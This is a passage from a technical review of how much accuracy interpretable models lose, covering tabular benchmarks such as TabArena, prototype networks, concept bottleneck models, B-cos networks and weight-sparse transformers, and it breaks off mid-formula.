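When Erickson and colleagues published the first leaderboard in June 2025, foundation models led only on small data sets. The overall leaders were LightGBM and two ordinary neural networks, TabM and RealMLP. By October 2026, LightGBM ranked 25th of 99 entries and the EBM ranked 58th, although a single method can have up to three entries.

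| Entry | Kind of model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1948 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1859 | 7.6% |
| TabPFN-2.6 | Foundation model | 1577 | 13.0% |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1561 | 12.5% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | Boosted trees | 1410 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | Additive model | 1254 | 20.6% |
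| Linear, tuned and ensembled | Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

An EBM would be expected to beat either of the two leaders on fewer than 2% of data sets. Its average error is roughly 22% higher than LimiX-2's, compared with about 17% for LightGBM. An organisation that replaced its EBM with boosted trees would therefore lose readability and get only about a fifth of the reduction in average error that LimiX-2 offers. The performance gap can therefore widen even if readable models get no worse.

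Foundation models do not lead on every kind of table. Grabocka also used BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes larger tables and more difficult tests. On its 13 largest classification data sets, tuned and ensembled RealMLP had an Elo of 1285 and CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, had 1237. The foundation models TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had 912 and 668. RealMLP and CatBoost also scored higher than both foundation models where the cases came in groups or their order in time mattered. The comparison did not include the October leaders.

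Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* describes a similar pattern in TabBench V2, a benchmark of 189 classification tasks. Foundation models won about 83% of the time. Boosted trees tended to do better on yes-or-no tasks with more than 44,000 rows, and on smaller tables where many columns contain categories instead of numbers. Boosted trees are still the right standard for judging an EBM on tables like these.

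Some foundation models may also have an unfair advantage. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lost in Aggregation* that the real tables used to train TabSTAR included some of TabArena's data. This overlap can't explain the whole trend, since TabAbax was trained only on artificial tables and still has an Elo of 1676.

Tschalzev and colleagues also reanalysed TabArena one data set at a time. They began with older baselines, such as random forests and linear models, and added 20 newer models in order of release, including foundation models up to TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2. On nine of the 51 data sets, none of the newer models improved on the older ones, so the standard that a readable model would have to meet had not risen. Readable models may still fall short of that standard, because the older group includes black boxes.

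In the same analysis, nine models were each the sole best on at least one data set, and the EBM was not among them. But a readable model that ties for best also loses no performance, and Elo is poor at revealing such ties. Tschalzev and colleagues added an imaginary model that came sixth on every data set, and it ranked first on Elo. Another imaginary model, which came first on slightly more than half of the data sets and last on the rest, did not reach the top ten. A model with a mediocre Elo may therefore still be as good as any other on a particular task.

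### Which readable model does best?

A fair estimate of the accuracy loss requires the best readable model for each task, which may not be an EBM. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is the largest comparison of readable models with one another. It covers nine methods on 137 regression data sets and seven on 79 yes-or-no classification data sets, with more than 700,000 training runs. It includes no boosted trees or deep networks, so it cannot measure the accuracy loss by itself.

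In regression, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found a stable ranking, with EBMs and symbolic regression at the top. Characteristics of the data, such as how close to linear the relationships were, also predicted fairly reliably which of two methods would do better. In classification, the methods' scores overlapped heavily, their order changed from one data set to the next, and the same characteristics did not help predict that order.

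Together with the TabArena results, this suggests that readable models do lose accuracy on regression tasks. EBMs are among the best readable models for regression, and LightGBM's lead over them is largest on those tasks. Symbolic regression is the main uncertainty, because it is not on the TabArena leaderboard and might do better than an EBM on some of them.

TabArena's figure for the EBM probably overstates how much accuracy readable models lose in classification. If the best readable method changes from one data set to the next, a developer who tries several and keeps the best should lose less accuracy than one who always uses an EBM. The overlapping scores also suggest, by Semenova and colleagues' quick check, that an accurate readable model may exist.

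Trying several methods takes computing time, and readable models can be slow to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls this an "interpretability tax" and finds it in methods that search for a small model, such as GOSDT. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, finding good settings took an average of 126 seconds for RuleFit, 21 for an EBM and about 8 for either kind of boosted trees. IAIML-R needed only 7 seconds, so a small model does not have to be slow to train. For tables of this size, even the slowest method takes only minutes, which is a short time for a model that will influence medical or lending decisions.

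### Why the studies disagree

Tuning has a large effect on the comparison. The October leaderboard includes all three versions of the EBM and LightGBM:

| Version | EBM, Elo | LightGBM, Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 1192 | 1184 |
| Tuned | 1220 | 1368 |
| Tuned and ensembled | 1254 | 1410 |

With default settings, the EBM has a slightly higher Elo rating than LightGBM. Tuning adds 184 points to LightGBM's rating but only 29 to the EBM's, and averaging several versions then adds roughly the same to both. A study would therefore find a clear loss of accuracy from using the EBM if it tuned both models, but none if it used the default settings. The choice of black box also matters, since CatBoost with default settings has an Elo of 1361, higher than the EBM at its best. Krishnamoorthy tuned all his models, so a lack of tuning does not explain why his EBM kept up with LightGBM.

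Averaging can also make an EBM harder to read. If several EBMs predict a price, their average is still an additive model, though it may have more pair terms than any one of them. But averaging predicted probabilities produces a model that can't be split into one contribution per term on the log-odds scale. In that case, the rating of 1220 for a single tuned EBM is the fairer figure for a readable model.

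Krishnamoorthy's data sets differ from TabArena's in ways that affect the result. He included only classification tasks, where the EBM's loss on TabArena is smaller. He also included very small data sets, such as one with 155 hepatitis patients and one with 303 heart patients. On these two and a diabetes data set with 768 people, the better version of IAIML beat all the other methods by 0.5 to 1.0 AUC points. That fits the theory that restricted models can do better when data are scarce. TabArena requires at least 500 training cases, which excludes the hepatitis and heart data sets.

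TabArena also uses each table as it is, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that constructing better features could change the rankings. A benchmark with fixed tables also doesn't measure how much readable models help analysts correct the data, which was one of Rudin's objections to DARPA's chart.

The same results can look close or lopsided depending on the measure of performance. In Krishnamoorthy's study, IAIML-A lost to the EBM on 29 data sets and won on nine. That record corresponds to an Elo gap of about 200 points, which is more than LightGBM's overall lead over the EBM on TabArena, yet the average difference in AUC was only 1.4 points. Elo ratings also depend on which methods are compared. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) lists the tuned and ensembled LightGBM at 1483 on the same 51 data sets, in a table of 37 methods instead of 99.

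Improvability can also mislead, because it expresses differences as a share of the error. In Grabocka's results for five foundation models, the errors (1 − AUC) on home-equity loan data ranged only from 0.1973 to 0.1985. On Polish company bankruptcy data, however, TabFM's error was 0.0047 and TabICLv2's was 0.0156. TabICLv2 could therefore avoid 70% of its error by matching TabFM, although their AUCs, 0.984 and 0.995, were only 1.1 points apart. A few data sets like this, where the best model is almost perfect, can raise a method's average improvability considerably. A gap of this size could mean many fewer false alarms for a bank that screens thousands of companies, but make little difference to an analyst who reviews ten.

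The studies also differ on which models count as readable. In *xRFM*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) present a method they call interpretable, which splits the data into large groups and predicts each new case from its similarity to the training cases in its group. A group can contain 60,000 training cases. The trained model also produces a table of the features and combinations of features that affect its predictions most. On 100 regression data sets, xRFM did better than 31 other methods, including boosted trees. But a person could not follow the sum of 60,000 weighted similarities behind a single prediction, so under the definition in this reference xRFM is a black box, even with its table of features. If xRFM counted as readable, LightGBM's lead over the best readable model on TabArena's regression tasks would fall from 365 Elo points to 19.

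A stricter definition of "readable" makes the performance loss larger. On Krishnamoorthy's 24 real data sets, the best model beats the explainable boosting machine (EBM) by 0.14 AUC points. If an EBM with more than 2,000 table cells is too large to count as readable, the best remaining readable model is RuleFit, and the gap grows to 0.91 points.

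## Can image models be made readable without losing accuracy?

Models for tabular data are readable partly because each column already means something, whereas a single pixel in an image means little by itself. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a rule like "if pixel 9,000 is dark, predict sparrow" would fail if the bird moved. People recognise a sparrow by features such as its beak or the bars on its wings, which cover many pixels and can appear anywhere in the picture. An image model therefore has to learn readable features like these before it can use them.

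Rudin has argued that interpretable models could match the accuracy of black boxes even in computer vision. Researchers have tried three main designs. Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models use an ordinary neural network to analyse the image and make only the last steps of the calculation readable, while B-cos networks change the arithmetic in every layer.

### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped design. It compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. On a data set of 200 bird species, it works like this:

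1. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds a vector (a list of numbers) that describes one region.
2. The model compares all 49 vectors with its prototypes, which are vectors for typical parts such as a head or a wing. Each species has ten prototypes, so there are 2,000 in total.
3. It converts each distance d into a similarity score, ln((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant, and keeps the highest score for each prototype.
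4. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype of that species' head scored 3.954 (a squared distance of about 0.02), and the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447 (about 0.31).

During training, the program moves each prototype towards parts typical of its own species and away from parts of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training photograph of that species, so it can display the matching patch. A reader can check the sum and see which patches the model matched. But a deep network produces the vectors, and the reader cannot see why it gives two patches similar ones.

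Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary versions of the same networks on cropped bird photographs. These results are now mainly of historical interest:

| Underlying network | Ordinary version, accuracy (%) | ProtoPNet, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
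| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 |

The average loss in accuracy is 0.8 percentage points, but the best ordinary network is 2.1 points ahead of the best ProtoPNet. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a leading black box, but the combined model has three times as many prototypes to read. On uncropped photographs, a combination of ProtoPNets reached only 80.8%, compared with 84.1% for the same black box.

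Newer prototype networks are more accurate, but so are newer black boxes. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs on the same bird images. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 84.5% accuracy, and the prototype network ProtoPool reaches 85.5%. With the more recent ConvNeXt-Tiny, the ordinary version reaches 88.4%, while the prototype designs PIP-Net and InfoDisent reach only about 84%. Switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-Tiny added 3.9 points to the ordinary version, but only 2.3 to PIP-Net and 1.1 to InfoDisent.

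The most favourable recent result comes from *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), whose model consistently outperformed the matching ordinary networks on five data sets of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. OPAL reserves a fixed set of slots for each class instead of learning where its prototypes should lie. The slots compete at every location in the image, so one region cannot strongly support several of them. Each slot takes its score from a single location, so the model can show exactly where each score came from. But a slot does not start out as a patch of a training photograph, so a reader has to work out what it stands for from the regions it responds to.

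All five data sets test whether a model can tell similar things apart, such as breeds of dog. ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of everyday photographs, has been harder for prototype networks. Janusz and colleagues list ten designs and count only three, including their own, as working at that scale. Another is InfoDisent, which lowers the accuracy of one vision transformer (a network that relates all the patches of an image to one another) from 81.1% to 79.2%, according to *AtomEx* (2026). *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) cites a medical example with a similar loss, in which a ProtoPNet variant had 87.3% accuracy and its baseline had 88.5%.

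### What people make of the prototypes

Showing people an image patch helps only if they can tell what the model detects in it. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) tested this with 15 people, using ten everyday categories so that participants didn't need to know about birds. They tried to guess a category from its prototypes, then judged whether each prototype was useful. They rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes totally useful for identifying the category, and 20% of those from ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

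A single patch is ambiguous. A picture of a red wing, for example, could stand for the colour, the feathers or the shape. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) proposed showing several patches for each prototype, so that people can see what they have in common. In its user test, people who saw these explanations were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 51.5% for people who saw ProtoPNet's, which was not significantly better than guessing.

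Larger studies often give participants an easier task. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) had people choose the more interpretable prototype in each of 1,104 pairs, where the two prototypes came from different methods. These choices can rank the methods, but even the better prototype in a pair may be hard to understand.

Some prototypes have no single meaning. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) gives an example that responds to both a bird's head and its wing. The paper compares models by purity, a score for how consistently a prototype picks out the same part. ProtoPool is more accurate than ProtoPNet (85.5% against 79.2%), but its prototypes are less pure (0.35 against 0.44). The paper also presents a method that splits a mixed prototype in two. Splitting ten of them raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 on images of real birds without reducing accuracy,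 but accuracy fell on artificial bird images.

Prototypes can also respond to changes that should not matter. Janusz and colleagues tested models on a benchmark of slightly altered images. ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, and InfoDisent's from 83.7% to 67.2%. The accuracy of one version of ProtoQuant, which matches each region to a fixed codebook of learned parts, fell only from 87.9% to 86.2%. But in ProtoQuant's transformer version, the highlighted location shifted about as much as in an earlier design. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to the methods used to draw the highlights. If they are right, a reader may be looking at the wrong part of the picture even when the model's calculation is stable.

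### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model uses units that people have named in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the calculation into two steps:

concept scores = g(image)

prediction = f(concept scores)

For a knee X-ray, one neural network scores ten features radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second, much smaller network uses only those ten scores to grade the arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct that score, and the second network will recalculate the grade.

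Koh and colleagues trained the two steps in several ways. In the sequential version, g learns the concepts first and f then learns to use its scores. The joint version trains both at once to minimise

(error in the prediction) + λ × (error in the concepts)

A small λ lets the model adjust its concept scores to improve the final prediction. The researchers tested these models on 36,369 knee X-rays and on the 200 bird species, for which they used 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

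| Model (2020) | Knee X-rays, RMSE | Birds, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck improved accuracy. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so ignoring the rest of the image loses little useful information. On the bird images, the joint bottleneck was 2.4 points less accurate than the black box. The gap grows to 3.7 points if the black box also learns from the concept labels, which it can do without being restricted to them.

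When the list of concepts is incomplete, some designs let extra information reach the final step. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested this on artificial images of robots, leaving foot shape out of the list. For robots with unfamiliar types of foot, one model's internal vectors could be used to recover the missing shape with 99% accuracy, yet the model made little use of this information. Even with all the listed concepts corrected, none of the designs that allowed extra information beat an ordinary network.

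A program can also find the concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a black box's internal activity into many separate patterns, and keeps only the patterns needed for the task. Its model matched or exceeded the black box it learned from on all six data sets tested. On five of them, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a simple classifier that could draw on all the patterns. On the sixth, a set of skin images called ISIC-7, it kept about half of the active patterns. This removes the need for labelling, but somebody still has to work out what each pattern means.

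### Concept leakage

A concept score can be correct and still carry information beyond the concept it names, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two of four bird species have black wings. The model scores these two 0.9 and 0.8 for "black wings" and the others 0.2 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, every answer is right, but the exact score also identifies the species. The final step can therefore treat 0.8 as a code for one species, while a reader would think the model had relied on wing colour.

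*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does:

leakage = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y))

Here H(y) is the information needed to identify the label, and I is the part of it that the predicted concept ĉ or the true concept c provides. Identifying one of four species takes 2 bits. Knowing whether the wings are black provides 1 bit, but the exact scores provide both bits, so the leakage is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

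Koh and colleagues' bird results may include some leakage. The joint model's concepts were about as accurate as the sequential model's (3.1% wrong versus 3.4%), yet it made far fewer mistakes in identifying species. Its exact concept scores may have carried extra information. The accuracy figures don't show whether this happened, because leakage doesn't directly affect performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out.

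Another test for leakage, used in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the image or its category, and retrain the model. If the model can still classify images accurately, the information must be getting through in some other way. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. LF-CBM, an earlier design that needs no hand-labelled concepts, leaked strongly because its final step predicted the category from the exact concept scores.

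Researchers can also change the concepts and see how the prediction changes. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) did this with concept embedding models, which use a whole vector for each concept instead of a single score. Correcting their concepts improved the predictions less than in an ordinary bottleneck, as one would expect if the model partly bypasses the concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) also supports this explanation. A simple classifier could match such a model's accuracy on birds when it had the internal vectors, but not when it had only the concept scores a reader would see.

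Measurements of leakage can be unreliable too. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their estimate depended on which classifier they used to detect the extra information. They tested the estimate mainly on artificial data.

The most direct fix is to round every concept score to yes or no before the final step. In the four-species example, this removes the leak, but the model can name the right bird only half the time. A second concept that separated the species within each pair, such as a long beak, would restore full accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the general point that the choice of concepts limits how far anyone can reduce the trade-off. It adds that concept embedding models, which were meant to help, may be less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks.

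*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing a model that has been using a bypass to rely on the bottleneck alone can substantially reduce its performance. That is a reason to allow a bypass where accuracy matters most. It also means that the accuracy of a model with a bypass shouldn't count as evidence that readability doesn't reduce accuracy.

### B-cos networks

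Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed what each unit of the network calculates. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. The answer depends on the size of the input, the size of the weights and the angle between the two vectors. A B-cos unit fixes the size of the weights at 1 and calculates

output = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|ᴮ × sign(cos θ)

where ‖x‖ is the size of the input and θ is the angle. With B = 2, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81, but a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.09. The unit can respond strongly only if its weights closely resemble the input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that are typical of the category.

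For any given image, each layer amounts to multiplying its inputs by a table of weights. Multiplying the tables of all the layers together gives a single table W(x), and the scores for all the categories are

scores = W(x) × x

The model calculates its score much like the amusement park's price formula, but without a constant and with weights that change for every image. Each pixel contributes its value times its weight, and these contributions add up exactly to the score. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to an already trained black-box model, are not generally guaranteed to add up this way.

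Exactness alone does not make the weights readable. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-cosification* that many ordinary networks also have an exact linear summary for each image, apart from constants, but people usually can't make sense of its weights. In a B-cos network, however, the weights for "dog" tend to look like the dog in the picture. The summary still applies to only one image and does not explain why the network arrived at those weights.

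The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with results from Böhle and colleagues (2022), *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), and Arya and colleagues (2024).

| Network | Year | Ordinary version (%) | B-cos version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 2022 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2022 | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 2022 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| Vision transformer with convolutional first layers | 2023 | 76.8 | 77.1 |
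| ResNet-152, long training | 2023 | 82.3 | 80.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 2023 | 82.5 | 77.5 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 2024 | 76.1 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, long training | 2024 | 80.9 | 77.3 |

B-cos networks match ordinary networks of modest accuracy but are less accurate than the better ones. The two ResNet-50 rows use the same design and differ only in how thoroughly the ordinary version was trained. The 2023 study suggests that researchers had carefully tuned ConvNeXt's training for the ordinary version, and that similar effort might improve the B-cos version. This is plausible but untested.

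For the 2024 results, Arya and colleagues converted networks that were already trained. They removed the constants, set B to 2 and trained the networks further. Five of the twelve converted networks beat the originals, though the originals did not get the additional training. Conversion was also up to nine times faster than training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy.

The 2023 study tested the explanations by putting nine photographs of different categories in a grid and checking where the positive contributions for each category fell. For a B-cos ResNet-50, 90.2% fell on the right photograph. This is good evidence that the contributions point to the right object, but the test does not measure whether people understand them.

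An exact explanation can be confusing when the model behaves strangely. Some B-cos networks learned to use the edges of the image to raise the score of every category and the object itself to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The maps correctly highlighted the edges, but a reader could learn little about the object from them. The researchers fixed this by changing the training target to reduce the pressure on the network to collect evidence against categories.

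On medical images, the result depends on the measure. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect pneumonia. Making ConvNeXt-base readable lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to about 79%, but raised its recall (the share of pneumonia cases it found) from 45% to about 80% and its AUC from 0.82 to 0.88. Higher recall with lower accuracy means more false alarms, which a hospital might accept. The rise in AUC matters more because it does not depend on where the developer sets the cut-off.

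The standard B-cos maps of these X-rays had a grid pattern that made them unsuitable for clinical use. The pattern came from the steps where the network shrinks the image by skipping positions, and blurring or filtering the image before those steps removed it. According to the researchers, more than half of the strongest evidence then fell inside the boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease. Only about a fifth of all the positive evidence did, so a radiologist looking at the whole map would still see a good deal of evidence outside the diseased area.

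### Comparing the costs

The designs differ in who pays for readability:

| Design | Extra human labour | Extra computing | What remains hard to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | No labels beyond the category of each image | Several training stages in most designs | Why two patches count as similar |
| Concept bottleneck | A label for every concept in every training image, unless a program finds the concepts | Little | How the network detects a concept, and whether its score leaks |
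| B-cos network | None | Up to 60% more time in the 2022 version | Why the weights take the values they do for an image |

Koh and colleagues' bird data need about 1.3 million concept labels (112 for each of 11,788 photographs), and the X-rays need about 364,000 from radiologists. The bird labels were so noisy that the researchers replaced them with the majority answer for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. This reduces the task to 22,400 facts about species, but a photograph is then labelled "black wings" even when the wings are hidden. Training on such labels encourages a model to recognise the species first and infer the concept from it, the reverse of what a reader would assume.

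Automatic labelling saves this work but can undermine the main practical benefit of the bottleneck. In *Measuring What Matters*, correcting a model's concepts usually made it more accurate when people had chosen suitable concepts, but could make it less accurate when the concepts were generated automatically.

Rudin's claim holds up best when a readable model is compared with an ordinary version of the same network. OPAL on birds and dogs, Koh and colleagues' model on knee X-rays and several B-cos networks on ImageNet all match or beat their ordinary counterparts. These examples refute the idea that a readable image model must be less accurate. They do not show that no accuracy is lost, because that depends on how readable models compare with the best model available. When the underlying network was ConvNeXt-Tiny, PIP-Net and InfoDisent lost about four points of accuracy on birds and B-cos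 lost five on ImageNet.

The claim also depends on accepting ProtoPNet and the concept bottleneck model as interpretable. A person can follow a tree with nine leaves from the first question to the answer, but most of the calculation in these two models happens in a network that nobody can follow. Rudin's definition is broad enough to include them because it covers lightly constrained models. A doctor could still use either kind of model to find out that it had matched the wrong part of an X-ray or mistaken an artefact for a bone spur. Someone would have to examine the underlying network with post-hoc methods to learn why it made that mistake.

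## What does readability cost in language models?

The readable image models had narrow tasks, such as naming a bird, so their developers could list the concepts that mattered. A language model may have to continue a recipe, a contract or a computer program, and nobody can list all the concepts it needs. Researchers have tried to make two parts of such a model readable: the calculation inside it, and the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

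### Why a language model's neurons mix meanings

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers usually score it by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 means that p was typically e⁻², or about 14%.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer:

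new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention copies information from other tokens into a token's vector, so the vector for "it" can include what the word refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. In the simplest version, each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. If the sum is positive, the neuron adds a fixed pattern to the vector, scaled by that sum. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

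These contributions add up, like the terms of an additive model. A reader could follow a prediction by listing the active neurons if each stood for one concept, but neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so concepts share neurons. For example, two numbers can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction on a plane, 120 degrees from the other two. Reading one concept then picks up −0.5 of either of the others, and a neuron that outputs zero for negative results removes this error. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

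A model can represent more features with the same number of neurons if each neuron responds to several of them. One would therefore expect a model whose neurons each respond to a single feature to need more neurons, or to predict worse at the same size.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2025) tried to prevent the mixing by removing most of the connections. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every neuron is connected to every number in the vector. A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many places. The team trained models on Python code, leaving as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. After each training step, the program kept the largest weights in each layer's tables and set the others to zero. It kept all the weights at first and gradually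 reduced the number, usually over the first half of training.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers. One is to decide whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. The program gave every node (a neuron, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number) an on-off switch and minimised

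(loss on the task) + c × (number of nodes left on)

This resembles Rudin's formula for small trees. A node that is switched off always outputs its average value, so it carries no information about the particular case. The nodes left on and the nonzero weights between them form the circuit for that task. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

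The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a comparable loss on text from the training distribution. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head finds the position that the first neuron marked and copies the quote type from the second neuron. When the researchers switched off only the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed.

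The team also predicted a mistake by reading a circuit. The circuit that counts open brackets averages over all the preceding tokens, so a very long list should dilute the count. The full model did close long nested lists incorrectly, and so did dense models of similar ability. Understanding each circuit took about one researcher-day, and the team had chosen three that looked simple.

### What the missing weights cost

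The comparison at equal loss does not account for what it took to reach that loss. In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. The best available combinations of circuit size and prediction quality form a frontier. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shifts this frontier, giving smaller circuits and better predictions, because the same number of connections can spread over more neurons. OpenAI's *Understanding Neural Networks Through Sparse Circuits* presents this shift as a sign that models could be both capable and interpretable.

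Gao and colleagues estimate that these larger, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. Part of the reason is that the fast circuits on a graphics chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a table break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The researchers expect better training methods and software to recover some of the lost efficiency, but they consider it impossible for sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones.

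The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text did not solve the problem, since it improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. They hope to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

### Do the small circuits describe the model?

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

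Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", had about ten nodes. There was no reason for the model to learn the nonsense rule, so the program had probably assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

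Another test used sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". In every sentence used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model still answered correctly 81% of the time, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Many of the pruned circuits were wrong on nearly all of these sentences.

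Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average values, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. With averages, as in the OpenAI study, even choosing between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. The factor of 16 is still good evidence that a sparse model's parts are easier to separate, but it does not prove that each circuit is the one the model uses.

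*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) avoids pruning by testing one weight at a time. Its program sets a weight to zero, finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and prompts a language model to describe what those places have in common. The description must be a short piece of Python code, such as a test for whether the current token is "import" or "from".

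Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the description applies brings the loss back to within 0.0001 of the original, this recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only where the description does not apply should recover little, say 10%. The score is the smaller of the first figure and one minus the second, here 0.9. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its description applies to no more than half of the text. In the strictest version, the score also had to stay high on ten fresh samples of text.

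| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text (%) | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on new text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0 | 0.4 |

Almost all the apparent explanations in the dense models were coincidences in the text. Drori's two models share an architecture, so sparsity is probably the cause of the difference between them. But even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description. Some of these weights may have a meaning that the descriptions could not express because they referred only to nearby tokens. The percentages also changed by up to 30 points when a different language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A description states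 only when a weight matters, not what it calculates.

### Limiting how many neurons are active

Another approach keeps all the connections but lets only a few neurons activate at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories. Each layer's MLP in their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest can be active for each token.

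In a test of 100 neurons, another language model described what activated each one, then used the description to tell ten new passages that activated the neuron from ten that did not. Its accuracy averaged 86.6% for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would give 50%. The dense model had 1,024 neurons per layer, and the sparse model used eight times as many to match its loss, which is the kind of increase one would expect from unmixing the neurons.

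From 35 models of different widths, the researchers estimated that

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

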